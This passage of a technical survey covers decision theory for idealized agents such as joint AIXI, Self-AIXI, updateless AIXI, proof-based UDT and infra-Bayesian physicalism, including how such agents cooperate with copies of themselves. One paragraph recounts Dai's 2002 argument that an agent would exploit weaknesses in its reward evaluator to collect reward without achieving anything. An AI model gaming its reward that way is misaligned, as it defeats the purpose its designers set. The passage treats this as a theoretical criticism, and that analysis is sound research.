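The last problem in the table separates the two evidential theories. The agent can first pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays. The policy-evidential agent knows that it wouldn't pet a kitten and takes this as evidence of good health, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't pay. This difference depends on a choice that has no consequences. In the paper's calculation, an infected agent that meets no kitten still makes a second choice, and says "no" only half the time. If we leave out that choice, the policy of never petting becomes slight evidence of infection, because healthy agents always meet a kitten and infected ones rarely do. Both evidential agents would then see the doctor.

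Everitt and colleagues also found that the causal agent's choice depends on how the modeller describes uncertainty. In one model of Newcomb's problem, the box's contents are a hidden state. In another, they are a matter of chance, with odds that depend on the action. The probabilities of actions and percepts are the same in both models, so the evidential agents choose the same way in each, but the causal agent takes both boxes in the first model and only one in the second. The original AIXI faces the same ambiguity when an action-dependent program and an action-independent one fit the same history.

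Wyeth and Hutter say that joint AIXI follows a kind of action-evidential decision theory. They call its rule somewhat short-sighted because the agent plans ahead without conditioning on the actions it intends to take later. Hutter's 2005 book contains another mixture that can be read as an attempt to update on intended actions in advance, but Wyeth and Hutter report, in an unpublished result, that it does not meet the formal conditions for an environment.

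### Can joint AIXI learn a simple rule?

Joint AIXI uses computable hypotheses to predict its own actions, but none of them matches its actual behaviour, just as none of AIXI's hypotheses matches AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use a very simple environment in which the action is 0 or 1, there is no observation, and the reward equals the action. The mirror program in the prisoner's dilemma follows the same rule, except that it sets the twin's move, rather than the reward, equal to the action.

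They use an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that, for some infinite series of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the rewards so far falls towards zero. This can't happen with the original AIXI, because one of its programs copies each action into the reward. That program is right whatever the actions are, so the probability of the whole series of rewards never falls below the program's prior weight. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because a hypothesis that predicts the rewards perfectly still loses weight when it predicts the actions badly.

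The failure is milder than it sounds. Some programs stop printing, so the joint distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff normalisation, a standard correction, divides each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the corrected predictions become accurate in every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions, as long as the history never ends. This includes the adversary's series, so even the uncorrected distribution must in the long run give very little probability to the wrong reward there. The missing probability is the probability that the history stops.

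Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose a series as confusing as the adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They doubt that the positive result extends to noisy environments, and they have no proof that learning is fast. In their view, these difficulties justify Hutter's decision to build AIXI on programs that read actions as inputs.

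They also describe a mixture that combines the two approaches. For each distribution over whole histories, it works out how percepts depend on actions, then mixes the results. A hypothesis gains or loses weight only through its predictions of percepts, not its predictions of the agent's actions. Actions can still be evidence within a single hypothesis. For example, under the hypothesis that a coin toss determines whether two machines both cooperate or both defect, the agent's own cooperation shows how the coin landed, and therefore that the other machine is cooperating too.

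Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives any series of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's does. Wyeth and Hutter remark that it seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT, but evaluates them by CDT's standards when it updates. An agent using this mixture would cooperate with a twin under the same condition as before, with p_C − p_D averaged over the hypotheses.

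### Self-AIXI

Predicting one's own actions doesn't by itself make them evidence about anyone else. Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023 to replace AIXI's planning, which looks ahead to the end of the agent's life, with something simpler. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, Self-AIXI has a mixture of environments ξ and a separate mixture of policies ζ, and takes the action

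$$\arg\max_a\ Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h,a)$$

where Q is the reward it expects if it takes action a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Each choice is therefore at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as the behaviour it predicted for itself. The policy mixture then learns to predict these better choices, and the next comparison starts from a better forecast. One step of planning on top of a forecast that already includes one step amounts to two steps, and so on.

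Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to that of an agent that plans without limit. One of these assumptions limits how much an unusual action can widen the gap between the reward the agent predicts for itself and the best reward it could get. Meulemans and colleagues report that universal mixtures don't satisfy it.

Self-AIXI treats its policy and environment as independent, so the difference p_C − p_D can come only from action-dependent programs, as it does for AIXI.

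### Agents that expect similar agents to act alike

Meulemans and colleagues merge the two mixtures into one. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes the agent's policy and its environment together, including any other players. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its percepts, and it evaluates actions by the action-evidential rule. What matters is how far its prior links policies to environments. For a universe with prior weight w, the paper measures this link as

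$$S=\log\frac{w(\text{universe})}{w(\text{policy})\,w(\text{environment})}$$

S is positive if the policy and the environment are more likely together than their separate weights imply, for instance because the environment contains a copy of the agent. If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent with the corresponding beliefs about its environment.

Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two such agents, with the usual payoffs. The agents care only about the current round, so neither fear of retaliation nor the value of information plays a part. Each gives a prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same set of policies. Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy from this set defects in each of the first k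 rounds if both players keep defecting. After k such rounds, the copy hypothesis has the weight αm_k, because it has to account for one policy. The independence hypothesis has to account for two, so its weight is (1 − α)m_k². The copy hypothesis is the more probable one when

$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}$$

The paper gives this as the condition for cooperation. A copy always matches the agent's move, and an independent player's move is unrelated to it, so the difference p_C − p_D equals the current probability of the copy hypothesis. The condition is therefore the same threshold of one half as before.

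Suppose, for illustration, that policies that always defect against a defector have a quarter of the prior weight, and that each round of defection rules out half of the other policies that remain. Then m_k is 1 at the start and 0.63, 0.44 and 0.34 after one, two and three rounds. If α is 0.3, both agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is 0.2 or below, they defect forever, because m_k never falls below 0.25. Unlike the ordinary agents considered earlier, these agents can learn from a long run of mutual defection when the rival program is "always defects", as long as enough of their prior belongs to policies that would have stopped defecting by now.

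Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. The saving is large for complicated agents but small for simple ones, such as two machines that always defect, because these take few bits to describe separately. They also prove that the universal prior always links policies to environments to some degree, but this doesn't show that the link is strong enough to produce cooperation, which requires a difference of more than one half in this game. They mention that some priors with strong links lead to the same predictions as priors with none.

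Since cooperating twins aren't in a Nash equilibrium, the paper defines two new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens when all the agents follow their policies. An *embedded equilibrium* also needs a "dependency distribution", which specifies what the other players would do if an agent took an action it never takes in equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in a single round is an embedded equilibrium if the dependency distribution makes the twins' moves match.

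The main theorem about repeated games is that the agents eventually come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If all the players also have the same mixture of universes, their behaviour comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the game repeats forever, that players see one another's moves and know their own rewards, and that each agent's prior includes the universe it is really in. That universe contains the agents themselves, so ordinary computable hypotheses aren't enough. The paper extends reflective oracles to supply the missing hypotheses. It also constructs an alternative, called a reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the predictions of a mixture whose programs can consult the inductor. This alternative requires all agents to have the same prior and limits how many steps ahead they can plan. The paper supports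 these claims with proofs and worked examples, not experiments.

Permanent mutual defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't imply that similar agents will cooperate. When agents have to learn their rewards from percepts, the concept rules out almost nothing. The paper proves that, in that case, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. The untested threat in the dogmatic prior is one such belief.

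Meulemans and colleagues also show that an ordinary agent can behave in the same way. They give it one environment that copies its current move, with prior weight α, and make the remaining environments independent opponents. The agent then starts to cooperate under the same condition as the self-predicting agent. The copying environment is the mirror program, so AIXI's framework can also produce any cooperation that self-prediction produces here. However, the ordinary agent believes that its move causes the other player's, while the self-predicting agent needs only to believe that the other player is probably like itself. Meulemans and colleagues consider the causal belief false and find it harder to justify giving it a large α.

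### Actions the agent expects never to take

The better an agent predicts its own actions, the harder it becomes to evaluate the alternatives. After a thousand rounds of mutual defection, joint AIXI may be almost certain that it will defect again. To evaluate cooperating, it has to condition on an action it considers extremely unlikely. If that action had probability zero, the calculation would require dividing by zero.

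Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability in every hidden state. They acknowledge that this conflicts with their assumption that the agent's real policy is deterministic. Meulemans and colleagues require something similar, which they call a grain of uncertainty. Including one completely random universe among the hypotheses satisfies this requirement.

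If cooperation has a small positive probability, AIXI can calculate p_C, but the result may depend on very unlikely hypotheses. Suppose that programs in which joint AIXI cooperates in round 1,001 have one ten-thousandth of the total weight. In some of them, both machines change their behaviour in that round. In the others, a fault changes only AIXI's move. If the shared change takes three bits fewer to describe, p_C is 8/9, and AIXI cooperates because p_D is close to zero. If the fault takes three bits fewer, p_C is 1/9 and AIXI defects. Further rounds of defection don't show which programs are right about what happens when AIXI cooperates.

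The same problem affects the equilibria. To show that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, Meulemans and colleagues take an agent that believes both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and then let ε shrink to zero. However small ε is, the agent's defection would mean that its twin defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2. But one could also give the probability ε to the case in which the agent defects and its twin cooperates. This agent also becomes certain of mutual cooperation as ε shrinks, but it values defecting at 3, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. No observation of two cooperating twins could distinguish these beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the dependency distribution determines which belief applies, and it comes from outside the agent, for example from a researcher who makes all the agents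 share the same parameters.

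## Would an updateless AIXI avoid these failures?

In an embedded equilibrium, an outsider must specify what a twin would have done if the agent had acted differently. In updateless decision theory (UDT), the world itself determines this. If the world runs the agent's algorithm in two places, supposing that the algorithm gives a different output changes both moves. The 2011 comment includes a request for a version of AIXI built on this idea, and the discussion that followed contains an outline of one.

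### The 2011 outline

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its action as input. The outline instead uses complete world programs, which run without any input. A program of L bits still has the weight 2^(-L). If a world contains the agent, the agent is one of the computations that the program carries out.

Like any updateless agent, this one chooses a whole policy, which the thread calls a strategy. For each world program, it works out what history would follow if its own algorithm carried out a given strategy. Many programs have the same history whatever strategy it supposes. These add the same amount to the value of every strategy, so it can ignore them. In the others, it reads off the rewards. The thread describes all this in words, but in symbols the agent would choose roughly

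$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{w}2^{-\ell(w)}\,U(w\mid A=\pi)$$

where w is a world program of length ℓ(w), A is the agent's algorithm, and U is the reward in the history that follows if A carries out the strategy π. AIXI discards programs that contradict its percepts, but this agent keeps them all. An observation only tells it which part of the chosen strategy to carry out.

An updateless AIXI cooperates with its copy. A world program that contains both players runs the same algorithm twice, so both make the same choice. No history has the agent defecting while its copy cooperates, which is the outcome that gives AIXI a reason to defect.

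In the coin toss that creates either 1,024 agents or one, each branch keeps its prior probability of one half. The number of copies doesn't change that probability, because the agent never considers which copy it is. The number matters only when the agent combines the copies' rewards. It presses the button if it adds the rewards and doesn't press it if it averages them, as it would under a plan made before the toss.

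In Newcomb's problem, the world program contains the predictor, which works out what the agent's algorithm will do. The closed box is therefore full only in histories where the algorithm takes one box, so the agent takes one box. It also takes one box when it can see the money, and it pays in counterfactual mugging, because it still counts the branches that its observations have ruled out.

### Gaps in the outline

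One participant in the thread had tried to write up an updateless AIXI a few days earlier and had given up. The most obvious problem was that it would probably be incomputable, like AIXI, so it couldn't find itself inside a computable world. A defender of the outline replied that the formula is a standard for choosing well, not a description of a machine. On this view, the formula determines what some ordinary reinforcement learner in the world should do, even if nobody can calculate the answer. This removes the contradiction, but the learner may not do what the formula recommends.

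This leads to a harder problem, because a world program without inputs has only one history, which already includes the agent's action. Once we fix a prior over programs and a utility for each history, there seems to be nothing left to optimise. Suppose we know that the agent chooses A. Then "the agent chooses B" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. It therefore implies that the agent earns a billion dollars, and "the agent chooses C" likewise implies that it earns a trillion.

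The defender answered that the formula makes sense only from the agent's own point of view, before it knows what it will do. An outside judge could ask which arguments the agent would discover if it had more time to think. One participant said they had tried to formalise this without success.

A world can also contain several instances of the agent that see different things and receive different rewards. Suppose one strategy gives 10 to one instance and 0 to another, while a second strategy gives 4 to each. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the worse-off instance. AIXI never has to choose between these standards, because each of its programs has a single reward channel. Nobody in the thread resolves how to choose between them, and one comment suggests that the notion of reinforcement learning may break down here.

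One way around this difficulty predates UDT. Hutter presented his theory to a mailing list in April 2002, and the next day Dai (2002) criticised its reward channel in *Re: decision theory papers*. In Hutter's model, the environment program evaluates the agent's decisions and issues the reward. Dai argued that unless the evaluating part is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit that part's weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything, as drug abusers do.

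Dai wanted to move the judging into the agent and give the agent goals about the internal state of the environment. People have goals like this, since they care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. He expected the change to be very difficult because it requires a theory of what goes on inside arbitrary programs, and very little of that theory existed.

With such goals, a world has one utility however many copies of the agent it contains. An agent that wants forests to survive doesn't need to know which robot received which reward. But someone has to define what counts as a forest inside an arbitrary program.

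### Proof-based agents

UDT combines two ideas, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) separate with a blackmail story in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher who can predict an agent from its source code has a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The researcher will release it only if the agent is sure to pay $100 million to have it switched off. Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that compares whole policies refuses to pay, because a policy of refusing prevents the attack.

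Choosing a policy isn't enough if the researcher obtained the agent's original code before the agent could change. A causal agent treats the behavior of the researcher's copy as fixed. If it expects the blackmail to come anyway, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid being modified to refuse. This limits Wyeth's suggestion that a causal agent could protect itself by building a successor that others can't exploit.

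The other idea in UDT solves this problem. The agent supposes a different output from its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs, including in the researcher's copy. *Proof-based UDT* does this with formal logic. It represents the world as a program E() that computes an outcome, and the agent as a program A() that computes a policy. It then goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it goes through the policies π and checks whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove the statement

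$$A()=\pi\ \rightarrow\ E()=o$$

It returns the first policy for which a proof exists.

In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, E() runs A() twice. The search starts with a payoff of 3 and finds no proof, because that payoff requires the twins to make different moves. It moves on to a payoff of 2, proves that cooperating leads to it, and returns "cooperate".

The updateless agent doesn't need to be told where it is in the world. If the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, the agent needs only a proof that the two programs are equivalent to treat the other program as itself. In the same situation, AIXI needs extra bits to specify a second entry point.

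One online sketch combines this method with AIXI's prior. The agent considers all programs as possible worlds, spends a limited time searching for proofs that an action guarantees at least a certain expected utility, and takes the action with the highest proven minimum. The sketch leaves open how to assign utilities to programs.

The puzzle about false statements can also make proof-based UDT choose the wrong policy. Suppose the agent is a program that always outputs "Low", and the outcomes of High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", the outcome is worth 3. The search may therefore return Med as the best policy, although High is better.

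The failure disappears when the algorithm evaluates itself. If it were provable in arithmetic that the algorithm won't choose some policy, the search would also find a proof that this policy leads to the best outcome. The algorithm would then choose it, contradicting the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the algorithm selects the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. This supports the defender in the 2011 thread, who thought the formula worked only when an algorithm used it to evaluate itself. Soares and Fallenstein still find the method unsatisfactory because it gives no sensible answer about what would have happened if a simple program had acted differently.

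The method also needs a device that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. In a world with real chance, there may be no proof that a policy leads to a definite outcome. The agent could instead calculate expected utility assuming that A() outputs π, but for any policy it doesn't choose, this means conditioning on an event with probability zero. Joint AIXI has the same problem with actions it never takes.

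Even an agent that finds all the proofs it needs can do badly. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human expects the agent to predict any choice and adapt to it, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so being the better predictor leaves it with less than the human.

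AIXI doesn't have to work out what follows from supposing, falsely, that it takes an action it won't take, because its programs accept any action as input. The updateless version gives this up to represent copies correctly, and logic alone isn't enough to work out what would follow from the actions it doesn't take.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, started from another weakness of AIXI, that its hypotheses may not include the real world. For example, the agent can't simulate a predictor that simulates the agent. In her theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said the theory solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar problems, or at least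 a very large class of them, in a completely formal way.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) extended the theory to agents without a boundary between themselves and their environment. The agent's hypotheses describe the physical universe and the outputs of programs together. The agent has no reward channel and instead minimises a loss that depends only on which computations the universe runs and what they output. This meets Dai's request for goals about what happens inside the world, although the agent cares about the computations and not about what physically carries them out.

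The central tool, the *bridge transform*, is a way to work out which computations the universe runs. It compares how the physical world would look under different outputs of a program. Suppose a lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 0 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 1. The difference is 0.7, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.7. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, the agent couldn't be sure that the universe runs the program. This test is close to the one in the 2011 outline, which counted a world only if its history depends on the agent's strategy.

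The agent finds itself by applying this test to its own source code. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if changing how the agent's program responds to a red room would change the universe. The hypothesis therefore doesn't need to specify where the agent is in the universe.

In a later interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked about a universe with ten identical copies of the agent. Kosoy answered that the number doesn't matter and isn't well defined. Two servers running the agent in separate rooms look like two copies, but they could stand side by side, or a single computer could calculate every byte twice to catch errors. She saw no clear point at which two copies become one.

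The 1,024 agents in the coin toss therefore count as one agent while they have the same experiences. With a fair coin, pressing the button is worth −49.5, so the agent doesn't press it. Such an agent couldn't maximize total reward across identical copies, because its loss doesn't depend on how many times the universe runs a computation.

When copies have different experiences, Kosoy and Appel let the best-off copy determine a selfish agent's loss, a definition they call somewhat arbitrary. In the earlier choice, the agent therefore prefers 10 for one robot and 0 for the other to 4 for each. Worlds with very many differing copies usually have little influence on the agent's choice. For example, if a universe runs the agent on almost every possible input, everything happens there whatever the agent does.

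The theory also differs from UDT. An updateless agent takes responsibility for every run of its program, including runs in which somebody has given it false memories. Kosoy and Appel argue that no one could prove that such an agent learns, because learning requires an agent to trust its memory. Their agent takes responsibility only for situations it reaches through an unbroken series of experiences that the universe has actually run. They call this rule tentative.

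### What physicalism proves, and its critics

Kosoy and Appel prove many properties of the bridge transform, but no theorem about games between copies. Two of their corollaries cover cases where a physicalist agent values each policy exactly as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent does. This holds if the agent is separate from its environment and nothing simulates it in situations that never happen. It still holds if the agent can also run other programs on a computer, provided those programs aren't tied to its own choices.

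The condition excludes the simulations that a predictor might run in counterfactual mugging. If a predictor simulates a selfish agent in a situation that never arises, the agent may count the simulated experience as its own, and the two theories can disagree. Kosoy and Appel leave this case to later work. Kosoy's claim about counterfactual mugging in the 2021 interview concerned infra-Bayesianism, so it doesn't automatically apply to physicalism.

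Kosoy and Appel also explain why there is no obvious "physicalist AIXI". They measure an agent's intelligence by how unlikely a randomly chosen policy is to do at least as well. A physicalist AIXI would have infinite intelligence on this scale, but the scale is undefined for incomputable agents because they have no source code to look for in the world. They expect computable agents to exist with arbitrarily high finite scores. If so, an endless series of better and better agents would take the place of the updateless AIXI requested in the 2011 comment.

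The main objection to the 2021 theory concerns its *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy is never harmful, however miserable its life. Yet people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. It arises because the agent can never rule out that the universe is running a given program, since a more detailed description of physics might reveal it. An agent that plans for the worst case then gains nothing by wanting a program not to run.

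*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the principle. Its "conservative" bridge transform rules out extra hidden computations unless the hypothesis requires them, so a hypothesis can specify that a program isn't running. The agent can then prefer that some computations not run, and a selfish agent with several differing copies no longer has to judge a world by the best-off one. Whoever designs the loss function has to choose how to combine the copies' rewards instead.

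The drawback of this change is that learning more can add possibilities that the agent had ruled out. In the post's example, there is one possible physical state and two possible results of a computation. An agent that knows nothing about the result concludes that the universe isn't running the computation. If the agent learns the result, it concludes that the universe is running the computation, though nothing physical has changed. The original transform doesn't have this defect.

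The post describes the lack of a theory of learning as the biggest remaining gap. It does not yet define how much a physicalist agent loses by starting out ignorant, or prove a limit on that loss. An online note argues that these agents can't in general learn which physical universe they are in, because some experiments are traps. With ample computing power, they could learn the outputs of computations, as long as running the computations has no side effects that matter.
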